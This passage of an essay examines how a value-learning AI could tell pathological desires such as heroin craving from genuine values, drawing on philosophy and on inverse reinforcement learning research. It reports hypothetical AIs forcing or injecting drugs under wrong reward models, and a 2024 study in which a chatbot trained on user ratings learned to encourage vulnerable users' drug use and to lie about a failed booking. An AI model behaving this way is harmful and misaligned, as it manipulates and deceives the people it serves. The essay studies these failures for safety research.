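| Desire | Before it began | While it lasts | After it has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heroin, for an unwilling addict | No | No | No |
| Heroin, for a willing addict | No | Yes | No |
| Love of a child the person did not plan to have | No | Yes | Seldom applies |
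| A monk's wish to pray, before he loses his faith | No | Yes | No |

Someone who has never used heroin has a clear head, but she doesn't know what it would be like or what it might do for her. While she is using it, she knows this better, but the craving may be why she approves of it. If we ask whether she wants to have the desire, her answer may also depend on whether she is intoxicated, in withdrawal or neither. If she is sober and, as Foddy and Savulescu hold, competent to decide for herself, we should take her answer seriously, though she may still approve of heroin because she craves it.

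After recovery, a person can compare life with and without the addiction. In *What is it like to be an addict*, Flanagan describes himself near the end of his own addiction as a "sick hollow vessel", made up of nothing but shame and desperation. Someone who remembers addiction this way has good evidence against it. But people who have recovered may differ from people who are still using, and they may want to believe that quitting was worth the effort.

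If we always trust the earliest answer, we correctly discount the craving for heroin but wrongly discount the love of an unplanned child. If we trust the answer people give while they have the desire, we correctly accept the love of the child but must also accept the willing addict's approval. If we trust the latest answer, we discount both the addict's craving and the monk's wish to pray, since both men say the same things at the same times. We could use different moments for different desires, but we would already need to know that heroin distorts judgement and that parenthood improves it.

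Watson's suggestion that we ask people in a calm moment seems more neutral, and it excludes answers from people who are drunk or in withdrawal. But it favours desires that still seem good when we don't feel them strongly. A widow who is calm because she has stopped missing her husband is not obviously a better judge of whether she should miss him.

People sometimes decide which moment's wishes should count by committing themselves in advance. Odysseus told his men to tie him to the mast and block their ears, so his later order to release him did no harm. Suppose the man in the opening example gives his wife his bank card in May, before she leaves, and asks her to keep it until August whatever he says. In June he begs her to return it. Most people would think she should keep it, because he foresaw that he would ask and accepted a real inconvenience to protect himself.

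Suppose the gay man, at 19, asks his pastor to keep him away from other men and to ignore him if he changes his mind. At 25 he falls in love and asks to be released. He foresaw this request as clearly as the heroin user foresaw his, and gave up more to prevent it. Yet most of us would side with his later self, because we think love would be good for him and heroin would be bad for the heroin user.

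### Disavowal for show

People may also say that they reject a desire when they don't. In an online debate about weakness of will, one commenter argued that smokers who claim they want to quit are often just trying to look better, since others think less badly of a helpless addict than of someone who says he smokes because he likes it. The commenter relied on the economist Bryan Caplan's Gun-to-the-Head Test, which holds that an alcoholic who would stop drinking at gunpoint was able to stop all along and preferred not to.

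The test shows at most that the drinker can stop, as most of the addicted pilots and doctors did when their careers depended on it. It doesn't show whether he wishes he had no desire to drink. Another commenter proposed a better comparison, in which a gunman makes a smoker give up cigarettes and a jogger give up running for a long time. The commenter predicted that the smoker would lose the urge to smoke and thank the gunman, while the jogger would remain resentful and start running again as soon as he could. The first commenter objected that many people return to drugs long after withdrawal is over, drawn by the memory of pleasure. But a person can relapse and still sincerely wish to stop, and gratitude after forced abstinence would be some evidence of that wish.

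Private writing can also help. In another online discussion, someone who had read an addicted man's notebooks after his death said he seemed to reject his addiction there too, where he had little reason to impress anyone. The reader thought he would have strongly preferred somebody to take control of that part of his life. This is one person's interpretation of one man, but it suggests that not all disavowal is for show. People may also falsely claim to be happy with a desire because admitting otherwise would be humiliating. A value learner that learned from people's descriptions of themselves could be misled in either direction.

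### Asking a better-informed person

Some philosophers ask what a person would want if she were better informed. This avoids the problem of insincerity, because a hypothetical person has no reason to try to impress anyone. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) explains Richard Brandt's version of the test, in which a thing is rational to desire if a person would desire it after *cognitive psychotherapy*. She would repeatedly and vividly picture the relevant facts, drawing on current science, publicly available evidence and logic. A fact is relevant if it would affect particular desires, so one that made her gloomy about everything would presumably not count.

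*Brandt's Instrumentalism* gives the example of a 20-year-old who wants to start smoking. She knows that at 60 she will be terrified of dying from lung cancer, but 60 seems too far away to worry about. Her desire is irrational by Brandt's test if picturing the facts would extinguish it. The test also works well for a teenager who smokes because he wrongly thinks it makes him attractive.

Heroin craving might pass the test, because thinking about the facts should not remove a craving that is insulated from belief. Brandt could reply that repeatedly picturing a fact does more than believing it. If the man pictured his empty house every time he thought of heroin, he might come to find the drug repellent. But vividly picturing heroin could also bring to mind the needle and the street where he bought it, which might set off the craving.

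*Brandt's Instrumentalism* considers a reading of Brandt on which a desire is rational if it survives the process for any reason. The man's craving would then be rational because what he knows doesn't affect it. We could instead treat survival as a sign that a desire is rational on other grounds, but then we would need to say what those grounds are.

Some good desires might also fail Brandt's test. The persecuted poet could lose his desire to write if he pictured a labour camp several times a day. A woman who would be a happy mother might stop wanting a child after months of vividly imagining childbirth and sleepless nights. Both would be imagining true facts, but the effect would depend on how frightening those facts were as well as how strongly they counted against the desire.

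The philosopher Peter Railton proposed a different idealisation in the 1980s. He imagined a version of you who has full and vivid information about you and your circumstances and reasons without error. In his account, your good depends on what this adviser would want you to want in your actual situation. A heroin user's adviser might feel the craving himself and still want the user not to have it, so a craving can fail this test even if no change in the user's beliefs would remove it.

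The adviser's answer still depends on the values he begins with. The gay man's adviser would lose any shame that rested on false beliefs about gay people's lives, but if he thought gay sex was wrong whatever its effects, he might go on thinking so however much he learned. The willing addict's adviser might learn everything about heroin and still approve. To be fully informed, he might also need to know what it is like to crave heroin, and that experience could itself make him approve. We would then have to decide whether he should experience heroin before or after family life, and how long he should have to recover, which is no easier than deciding when to ask an ordinary person whether he wants his desire.

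Even a well-informed person might never settle whether they want to have a desire. In a forum discussion about how AI systems could learn people's preferences, one commenter imagines a philosopher who uses heroin and wonders whether it satisfies his preferences as a whole. The drug always feels the same, but he keeps changing his mind after introspection, a philosophical argument or a look at brain scans, and he can never be sure that he won't change it again. The commenter suggests that further reflection might not converge on an answer, or that there may be no fact about whether some drives are values or biases. Another commenter agrees that the question has no definite answer in principle but thinks people can still make some good judgements in practice.

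Frankfurt says that someone with an unresolved conflict among his second-order desires is in danger of having no second-order volition. If the philosopher is in that position, his craving is not alien to him, but he doesn't endorse it either, even if heroin is ruining his health.

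## Why behaviour alone does not tell a value learner which desires to discount

If asking people about their desires does not settle which ones to discount, a value learner could watch what they do instead. *Inverse reinforcement learning* methods infer what someone is trying to achieve from their actions. They describe what the person values with a *reward function*, which gives each outcome a number. They also need a *planner*, an assumption about how those values lead to behaviour. The simplest planner is perfectly rational and always chooses whatever leads to the most reward.

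### The heroin model

In a 2016 post called *Heroin model*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong shows how the rational planner can go wrong. He imagines an AI that can either force heroin on a person or leave her alone. She then responds in one of five ways, from strongly seeking heroin to strongly avoiding it. Her response barely affects how well things go for her, but it reveals what she wants. She will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on her, and mildly avoid it if the AI leaves her alone.

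We can rate a person's attitude to heroin from 2, if she strongly wants it, to −2, if she strongly wants to avoid it. If her attitude is 2, forcing heroin on her scores 2 and leaving her alone scores −2. If her attitude is −1, forcing it on her scores −1 and leaving her alone scores 1.

Her attitude might also depend on what the AI does. The pair (2, −1) describes someone who strongly wants heroin if the AI forces it on her but mildly wants to avoid it otherwise. Forcing it on her scores 2 because she gets something she strongly wants, and leaving her alone scores 1 because she avoids something she mildly dislikes. There are 25 such pairs, including five in which her attitude is the same either way.

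At first the AI does not know how she would react, but it has a rough idea that people think heroin is bad. It gives a probability of 0.45 to (−2, −2) and 0.45 to (−1, −1), which leaves 0.1 for everything else. The case for leaving her alone is weakest if all of that 0.1 belongs to (2, 2). Even then, the expected scores are:

- forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15
- leaving her alone: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

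So the AI leaves her alone.

Suppose that before it acts, the AI learns exactly how she would react in each case. It also assumes she is rational, so she always seeks or avoids heroin just as strongly as she wants to. The table shows how it would assess four of the pairs.

| Attitude if forced, if left alone | Predicted behaviour if forced | Predicted behaviour if left alone | Fits the facts? | Score for forcing | Score for leaving her alone |
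|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −2) | Strongly avoids | Strongly avoids | No | −2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | Avoids | Avoids | No | −1 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | Strongly seeks | Strongly seeks | No | 2 | −2 |
| (2, −1) | Strongly seeks | Avoids | Yes | 2 | 1 |

None of the other 21 pairs fits either, so the AI becomes certain of (2, −1). Forcing heroin on her now scores 2 and leaving her alone scores 1, so the AI forces it on her.

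Armstrong argues that the AI has the wrong planner. Heroin overrides what she wanted before, so she would seek more of it whatever her original attitude was. If the AI assumed this, it would learn only from her mild avoidance when left alone. It would then favour (−1, −1), which is simpler than (2, −1) and had a much higher prior probability, and it would leave her alone. But the AI cannot discover that its planner is wrong just by watching her. Any behaviour is compatible with perfect rationality if the reward function is complicated enough, and in this case learning to predict her better led the AI to treat her worse.

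### Putting the two outcomes on one scale

A commenter on the post objected that her behaviour does not support the scores of 2 and 1. Suppose we subtract 1,000 from every score in the case where the AI forces heroin on her. She would behave the same way, because she has no say in whether the AI forces it on her, and once it has, seeking more is still her best option. But forcing her would now score −998, while leaving her alone would still score 1. The AI's choice therefore depends on which of these reward functions it thought more likely before it observed her.

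Suppose a drug's only effect is to cure its own very unpleasant withdrawal symptoms. A perfectly rational person would avoid the first dose, but if she had taken it, she would desperately seek the second. Her seeking it would not show that she is better off than if she had never taken the drug, because the drug itself created the need it relieves.

Armstrong agreed that adding or subtracting a constant does not change behaviour. But he replied that this problem arises whenever we compare reward functions, so an AI needs a way to put them on the same scale anyway, and that method might also work for the two cases here. He had designed the model for an AI that estimates how rewarding something is from how hard the person later tries to get it. By that method, her desperate efforts to get heroin are evidence that she is better off if the AI forces it on her.

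The commenter preferred to look at whether she tries to bring about or prevent the event itself. If she would barricade her door against the AI, the AI should score forcing heroin on her lower than leaving her alone. If she never tries to influence what it does, it should score the two equally and have no reason to force her. This is a better method, but Armstrong's model gives her no way to influence the AI. Her behaviour might also change with time, since she might barricade the door today but hold it open after a week on heroin.

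Armstrong adds that once she is dependent, the AI could offer her heroin for saying that some reward function is truly hers. If it still assumed that she was rational, it could take her answer as proof of whichever reward function it chose. The commenter expected a precise version of this argument to fail for the same reason as before. The objection undermines the claim that the AI *will* force heroin on her. But it doesn't help a value learner determine whether forced heroin would be slightly better for her than being left alone or a catastrophe, because her behaviour is equally compatible with both.

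The same pattern can occur with a single sock in place of heroin. The woman mildly avoids buying socks if the AI leaves her alone, but if it gives her one, she searches hard for another to match. The reward function that fits is again (2, −1), and the AI again acts to create a strong desire that she can then satisfy. But giving someone a sock is not sinister. The difference is in what heroin and socks do to people, which the AI cannot learn from the five possible actions.

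### Any behaviour fits many sets of values

The sock and the heroin illustrate a more general problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an AI that already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It still has to divide that behaviour into a reward function and a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour.

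Suppose the man in the opening example is standing outside his old dealer's house, and he buys heroin instead of going home. At least three descriptions fit his choice.

| Description | Value of buying | Value of going home | Planner | How an AI would help him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He is rational | 1 | 0 | Chooses the more valuable option | Bring him heroin |
| He is compulsive | 0 | 1 | Buys heroin whatever he values | Help him stay away from the dealer |
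| He wants the opposite of what he does | −1 | 0 | Chooses the less valuable option | Keep heroin away from him |

The values in the row for the compulsive man could be anything, because his planner does not use them. We can also extend all three descriptions to the rest of his life by assigning values to everything else he does in the same way, so observing him in more situations would not help us tell which description is right.

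An AI that acts on a guess about a person's reward function could do serious harm. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result about *regret*, which is how much better things could have gone, as measured by the true reward function. If the largest possible regret in some situation is 100, then whatever the AI does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and gives a regret of at least 50.

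### Why the simplest description may be wrong

An obvious objection is that nobody could plausibly want the opposite of everything they do. Scientists also face many theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Suppose the shortest program that gives a planner and reward function for the man is a million characters long. Since this program already contains everything needed to work out what he would do, adding perhaps a hundred characters gives a description on which he is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what the program predicts. A different short addition gives one on which he does what the program predicts and values nothing. If we reverse both what he values and what the planner aims at in any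 description, his behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer. So a preference for simplicity hardly distinguishes what a person wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think that a description most of us would find reasonable is longer than these strange ones, because it must include a lot of information about which actions are mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable description must specify how far each person's offers were mistaken. It must also adopt one view of what is rational where people disagree, as they often do, both between and within cultures.

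This last step is an informal argument, and the paper calls its conclusion a conjecture. A critic can fairly reply that a reasonable description could be very long and still be the shortest one available, if people's behaviour comes from wanting things and pursuing them imperfectly. We still look for the laws of physics, even though they are complicated and other theories could be built to match the same events. But even if the reasonable description is the shortest, its opposite is only slightly longer. Which one is shorter could also depend on the programming language, since each language makes some things easier to write than others. It would be unwise to decide whether to bring a man heroin based on so small a difference.

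A commenter on Armstrong's plain-language version of the argument suggested that a few obvious assumptions might solve the problem. That morning he had picked up a knife and made a sandwich rather than stabbing himself, so any theory on which he wanted to stab himself could be thrown out. A large collection of such examples might exclude most of the dangerous reward functions. Armstrong replied that many wrong reward functions would remain, and that adding enough examples to exclude them would amount to specifying the right one by hand.

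If a man makes himself a sandwich, it is implausible that he always wants the opposite of what he does. But he can be rational about sandwiches and compulsive about heroin, so we can't tell from everyday examples like this whether his buying heroin is like making the sandwich or is a lapse. To decide that, we need an assumption about heroin or about what lapses look like.

### Looking inside the person

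We might hope to learn more from the brain than from behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob with a strong hand, and she calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. Her action is the same either way, but the process behind it differs. If she calls because she works out from the cards that she will probably win, she presumably wants the money. If she calls because she judges from his confidence that she will probably lose, she presumably wants him to win.

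Examining an agent's internal process helps only if we know what each part of it means. Armstrong describes a simple machine that presses one button until somebody presses a button marked X, then switches to another. Even though we know its whole program, we can interpret pressing X as coercive brain surgery, as freeing the machine from annoying social obligations, or as changing which button gives it pleasure. Similarly, a recording of a heroin user's dopamine could reveal his true reward function only if we had already decided how dopamine relates to his values.

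Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a value learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to value or what counts as rational. Observation alone cannot establish these assumptions. People often agree when they judge each other's desires and mistakes, so they must share some of them.

Even good assumptions may fail to protect someone if the AI also considers bad ones. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an AI overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her behaviour serves that reward function badly, as it might by injecting her with a drug. Suppose the AI is 95% sure that the injection would override her reward function, but leaves a 5% chance that her new desire for the drug would reflect her real values. Her life without the injection is worth 10 either way. With it, her life is worth 2 in the first case but 200 in the second, because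 the new desire is so easy to satisfy. The expected value of injecting her is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 200 = 11.9, which is more than 10, so the AI injects her. The figures are invented, but they show that an AI may create a desire even when it is nearly certain that the desire is not a real value.

### Building a person's biases into the model

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, begin with someone who smokes every day, wishes he could quit and regrets each cigarette. A model that treats his mistakes as random may predict his smoking very well and still be wrong about what he values. They therefore model him as a planner who may have false beliefs and the hyperbolic discounting that Ainslie uses to explain broken resolutions. Their program then estimates his values and these faults together.

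In one example, Alice is walking to lunch, and the short route to a vegetarian cafe takes her past a doughnut shop. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 as soon as she reaches the shop, and lunch at the cafe is worth 10 one step after she arrives. She divides each value by one plus the number of steps she must wait. When she sets out, the doughnut is four steps away and worth 5/5 = 1, while the benefit of lunch is six steps away and worth 10/7 = 1.43, so she heads for the cafe. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 5 and lunch only 10/3 = 3.33, so she goes in.

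Evans and colleagues call Alice *naive* because she fails to foresee her change of mind. Beth has the same values but is *sophisticated*, and knows that on the short route she would end up with a doughnut. On a longer route that avoids the shop, the benefit of the cafe is eight steps away and worth 10/9 = 1.11. That is better than a doughnut worth 1, so she takes the longer route.

The program considers many combinations of values, beliefs, discount rates and random error, and gives more weight to those that make the observed route more likely. From three trips in which the same person chose doughnuts twice and took a detour to the cafe once, it inferred a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A program that allowed only for random error inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When 50 people judged the same trips, 54% thought she preferred the cafe.

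For addiction, the detour is the most useful part of this example. If the man in the opening example often crosses the road to avoid his dealer's house, a program of this kind can treat his purchases as lapses. A willing addict has no reason to avoid the house, so behaviour can sometimes distinguish the two men, provided the program already assumes that people lapse in this way.

But the evidence for the method is modest. A probability of 0.59 is not much better than a guess, and the margin of error for the human judges was seven percentage points, so it is unclear whether most people would agree with the program. When people did not know what the walker believed, they were more likely to explain her route by suggesting that she had not realised a closer doughnut shop was open than that she had given in to temptation. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that their walks around a grid are very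 simple, and that researchers need a better standard than agreement with human judges.

The program can also detect only the faults its designers included. Heroin craving may be triggered by a cue rather than by the drug being available soon, and a program that modelled only discounting could misclassify that craving as a strong preference. Although the program calculates how steeply Alice discounts the future, its designers decided that her undiscounted values are the ones that count. That decision is reasonable for lunch, but it is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say no amount of observation can supply.

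### What newer results add

Skalse and Abate (2024) make the limits of this approach more precise in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. They ask what we could learn about someone's values if we knew exactly how she discounted the future and had unlimited data. In their example, joining a gym has a value of −1, exercising −16, and a later benefit 30. With the discounting in the doughnut example, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at first, so she joins. Once she is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

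It is not obvious which of her two judgements an AI should serve. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of people who discount in this way generally does not reveal enough about their reward function to identify the best course of action. They note that Evans and colleagues had not worked out how much their own method could recover.

The problem is worse if we are slightly wrong about the planner. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate find that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that psychology can make these assumptions more accurate, but that no realistic model of a person will be free of error. A model of craving could therefore be accurate enough to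 predict relapse but not to infer what the person values.

Some ambiguity remains even if people are nearly rational. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), if we give someone a suitable bonus for entering a situation and take it back when she leaves, her behaviour never changes. Seeing people in different environments can help. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the environments differ enough, a learned reward function will work in new ones even though it is not fully determined. But this helps with people whose planner we know. It does not remove Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, which remains even when we know what someone would do in every environment.

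Similar problems affect the training of language models, which often learn from people's choices between two answers. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) assumes that the strength of an observed preference equals the real difference in value times the attention the person gives it, plus any habitual leaning towards one option. We cannot separate these three quantities using choices alone. Suppose the man outside his dealer's house has no habitual leaning and goes home on 60% of evenings, which is a preference strength of about 0.4 on Xing's scale. He may give his marriage and job full attention and think going home is better by only 0.4, or he may give them a twentieth of the attention they deserve and think going home is better by 8.

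Xing found signs of such distortion in votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from language models. If A beats B by 1 and B beats C by 1, then on a single scale of quality A should beat C by 2. The votes departed from this pattern by more than chance would explain. Xing's theory predicts this if attention varies between comparisons, but so do other theories. In a separate study of simple visual judgements, response times carried information that people's choices did not, so a value learner may learn more by recording response times too.

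Other recent proposals succeed by making stronger assumptions. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) assumes that deliberation and a second, more automatic system both influence every choice. It proves that a person's deliberate ranking can then be recovered from their choices among two and three options, but not from choices between two alone. That would be valuable for an unwilling addict, but if craving has also taken over someone's deliberate judgement, the method would recover a ranking that favours the drug. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) gives less weight to choices that biases are likely to have affected, so to use it with heroin we would first have to decide that craving is a bias.

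*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead trains a program on examples of flawed behaviour paired with the correct reward functions, so the designers don't have to describe the flaws. But someone has to supply those reward functions, which for heroin users means deciding in advance which of them value the drug. A heroin user's planner may also be changing. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that Evans and colleagues, like others who model human error, assume that a person's way of behaving stays the same over time, which is a poor description of someone's first six years on heroin.

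A value learner can at least avoid false confidence. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies an approach like that of Evans and colleagues to choices made by language models. The method tracks how far either a stronger preference or a different flaw in decision-making could explain the same choices, so its estimate of the preferences reflects that uncertainty. For the man in the opening example, it might report that he either values heroin highly or has little control over his craving. The AI would still have to decide whether to help him buy heroin.

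*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a limit on how reliably an AI can tell from behaviour alone which desires to discount. If two men have identical histories, but one would be best served by help getting heroin and the other by help quitting, an AI that sees only their histories must treat them alike. If it chooses to help with quitting 70% of the time, it is right 70% of the time for the man who needs help quitting and 30% of the time for the other. Whatever percentage it chooses, it is wrong at least half the time for one of them, and a longer history of the same kind doesn't change this.

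The same paper lists three things that could tell the two men apart: a reliable statement of what each wants, an experiment that changes his situation, or a justified assumption about what people like him value. A heroin user's statement may be insincere or shaped by the craving, and an experiment that gives him heroin could change what he wants. Any rule for discounting pathological desires would be an assumption about what people like him value, so its designers would have to justify it by something other than how well it predicts his behaviour.

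## Turning the criteria into rules for a value learner

Designers can test a rule for discounting desires on cases where they already know the right answer, though not by how well it predicts behaviour. They can also ask what information a system would need to apply the rule, and how much harm the system would do when the rule was wrong. Strength alone is a poor criterion, because a system that discounted every strong desire would leave the starving woman without bread. The other marks of pathological desire are more promising.

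### Comparing strength with satisfaction

A system could apply the idea of disproportion by comparing what someone gives up for a thing with how satisfied he says he is afterwards. It would first have to put the two on one scale. Suppose the man in the opening example has rated a few hundred purchases from 1 to 10. Things he would work one hour for average 3, things he would work four hours for average 5, and things he would work ten hours for average 7. He would work 40 hours for a dose of heroin but rates it only 5, so the system treats the dose as if he would work four hours for it.

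The result depends on when the system asks for a rating. Someone in withdrawal might rate a dose 9 as soon as it takes effect and 2 the next morning. A new user who still enjoys heroin might rate it 9 both times, so the rule would start to discount his craving only after he was addicted.

Ratings also have a maximum. A father might give up ten years' wages to save his daughter's life, but he can only rate the result 10, which he might also give an excellent holiday. The rule would then treat his love for her as hugely disproportionate. It would treat the persecuted poet's desire to write the same way, unless writing a poem satisfied him enough to match years of danger. And a widow who longs for her husband never gets what she wants, so she has nothing to rate.

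### What chatbots learned from users' ratings

Ratings are even less reliable when the system can influence them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get good ratings from simulated users. In each round, Llama held thousands of conversations, and another language model rated its replies as a user might. The researchers then trained Llama to give more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated. They repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

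In one setting the chatbot acted as a therapist. The users described temptations such as drinking, gambling and drug use, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged them to give in. One invented user was a 49-year-old manager who had smoked for over 25 years and had just learned he had high blood pressure. He asked whether it was too late to quit. The model's earlier safety training made it respond well to such people at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging users to take drugs, steal and commit violence.

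Most real people would probably not reward a therapist for this, so the researchers also tried a mixture of users. They described some as easily led and had them reward encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful desires and still gave the others suitable advice. It did so even when the descriptions left out that they were gullible. Treating the two groups differently was the only way to get the highest ratings from both.

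Harm of this kind is hard to find. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who checks 50 random conversations has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing none with a vulnerable user. At that rate, the trained model also scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The remedies only partly worked. Williams and colleagues mixed examples of safe behaviour into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, but this did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting. It also raised the model's scores on standard tests, which could make a harmful model look safe. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it stopped lying but learned to talk people out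 of booking.

When the researchers let a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified encouraging harmful behaviour by appealing to the user's well-being. So if a value learner explains that heroin would be good for someone, its explanation may just be a result of the training that made it recommend heroin.

The experiment shows what a model can learn from users who reward encouragement, but not how many real users would do so. Each therapy conversation was also only one exchange long. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, learned similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues cite a study in which training on human raters' feedback taught language models to mislead the raters, though with less at stake.

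Under the satisfaction rule, a system should not be rewarded for the same ratings it uses to detect cravings. Designers could collect some ratings weeks later and keep them out of training. Those ratings would reveal whether a smoker regretted taking the chatbot's advice, but not whether the chatbot had persuaded the smoker to stop worrying.

### Treating felt reward as evidence

Under the malfunction criterion, a value learner would instead ask what caused the good feeling. Some AI safety researchers think people treat feelings of reward as evidence about their own values and can decide that the evidence is misleading. Suppose a woman enjoys escamoles, a Mexican dish, and then feels disgusted when she learns it is made of ant larvae. She reflects that any insect in her mouth would disgust her, however good it was, so she gives her disgust less weight.

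A value learner could reason about heroin in the same way. Suppose it assigns a 20% chance to heroin being worth having by the man's own values. It puts the probability that he will feel a strong reward at 0.9 if heroin is worth having and 0.1 if it is not. He does feel a strong reward, so the chance that heroin is worth having rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. Then the system learns that heroin acts directly on the brain and would produce the feeling with probability 0.9 in either case. His feeling is therefore no longer evidence about his values, and the chance returns to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.72), or 20%.

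This makes the answer depend on the original 20%, which has to come from somewhere else. The rule also works poorly for painkillers. Morphine acts directly on the brain too, so the same calculation would imply that a patient's relief is no evidence that morphine is good for her. We could reply that relief from pain is good whatever causes it, but a willing addict could say the same about euphoria.

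In an online exchange, one of the researchers behind this idea gave heroin as an example of a reward signal that goes wrong. He suggested that people become suspicious when they find doing something rewarding but don't find it rewarding to think of themselves as someone who does it. The other participant replied that this mismatch happens all the time, such as when people decide what to eat, and that it is unclear what an AI should do about it.

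He drew a different contrast. He would be happy for an AI to stop his nose itching instead of scratching it, but if he wanted children, he would not want an AI to remove that desire. The man who craves heroin would let an AI remove his craving, whereas the starving woman would want to lose her hunger only if she also got food. This test is close to asking whether people endorse their desires, so it has the same trouble with shame and with willing addicts.

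Another critic argued that we can always treat an odd feeling either as an error or as part of a person's values. If a woman loves singing except when she is ill, perhaps illness hides how much she values it, or perhaps she values singing only when she is well. The researcher accepted that evidence might never settle such questions completely, but thought this was ordinary uncertainty, like a small remaining doubt about the exact temperature of a gas. That is reassuring if the possible answers are close together, but with heroin they are far apart, since an AI would fetch the drug under one answer and help the man avoid it under the other.

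### Following the person's own model

A system could also let people decide which of their drives are values. Armstrong explores this in *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, using the example of irrelevant numbers that affect what people will pay. A woman might plan her shopping as if such numbers had no effect on her. She would be wrong about what she will do, but Armstrong argues that she could still be right about what she values. The case is stronger if she avoids seeing the numbers when she knows they would affect her. An AI could then treat the effect as a bias and define her values as the ones she thinks she has.

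This works well for the man in the opening example, who sees his craving as something to guard against and may cross the road to avoid his dealer's house. The system would need to know his plans, the precautions he takes and how he describes himself. Evans and colleagues' program could also learn from his detour, but only by assuming a particular cause of lapses, such as steep discounting of the future. Armstrong's rule doesn't require a theory of what causes lapses, so it could also apply to cravings triggered by cues.

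However, people can be wrong about their values as well as their behaviour. A man might think he doesn't care about his brother until the brother falls ill. The gay man whose church taught him to be ashamed also takes precautions against his desire and doesn't count it among his values, so the system would help him suppress it. A willing addict's plans include heroin, so the system would help him get it. Some people, like the philosopher who keeps changing his mind about heroin, have no settled model to follow. Armstrong left the question of how to handle errors and contradictions in people's models for later work.

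### Limiting how often a behaviour is repeated

If acting on a desire helps to perpetuate it, a system could limit how often it helps someone satisfy that desire. *A Hormetic Approach to the Value-Loading Problem* (Henry et al., 2025) proposes limits based on *hormesis*, in which a little of something is beneficial and a lot is harmful. The paper assumes that each pleasant experience leaves a weaker but longer-lasting unpleasant after-effect. If someone repeats the experience before the after-effect has faded, the after-effects add up.

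Suppose the first short video a woman watches in an evening is worth 4 to her, and each further video is worth 1.5 less than the one before.

| Videos watched | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the latest video | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −2 | −3.5 | −5 |
| Total value | 4 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7 | 5 | 1.5 | −3.5 |

She does best if she stops after three. Henry and colleagues call this point the *hormetic apex*. The *hormetic limit*, beyond which the total is negative, comes after six in this case. They would have an AI aim for the apex and treat the limit as a safety margin.

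Their main example is an AI that makes paperclips for an office of ten people. In their simulation, the best rate was about 0.015 paperclips a minute, or roughly one an hour, and the limit was about 0.025. The best size for a single batch was five, and the limit was about 12. But the researchers had decided in advance that the office needed one an hour, or a batch of five, and adjusted the size of the after-effect until the simulation gave those numbers. The example shows how to represent a limit we already know, but not how to discover one.

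To find a limit for heroin or videos, researchers would have to track how people feel for hours or days after each use. Henry and colleagues suggest asking people about their mood several times a day, perhaps together with brain scans, but say there has been little research on how quickly emotional responses fade. They have also designed a tool that restricts harmful or polarising content in a social media feed based on what the user has recently seen. So far they have tested it only in simulations.

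A limit suits morning coffee quite well. The researchers cite an analysis of 12 observational studies that linked drinking up to 600 ml of coffee a day with a lower risk of depression, and drinking more with a higher risk. A limit suits a newborn's parents badly, because the baby needs feeding at night however tired and miserable they are. A limit on opioids would also have to differ between a patient in pain and someone who takes them for pleasure. The researchers accept that pleasure is an imperfect proxy for what people value.

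### Penalising changes that the system causes

Limits on repetition don't stop a system from creating a desire. Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and video sites, may have an incentive to do this if some preferences are easier to satisfy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested a way to discourage it.

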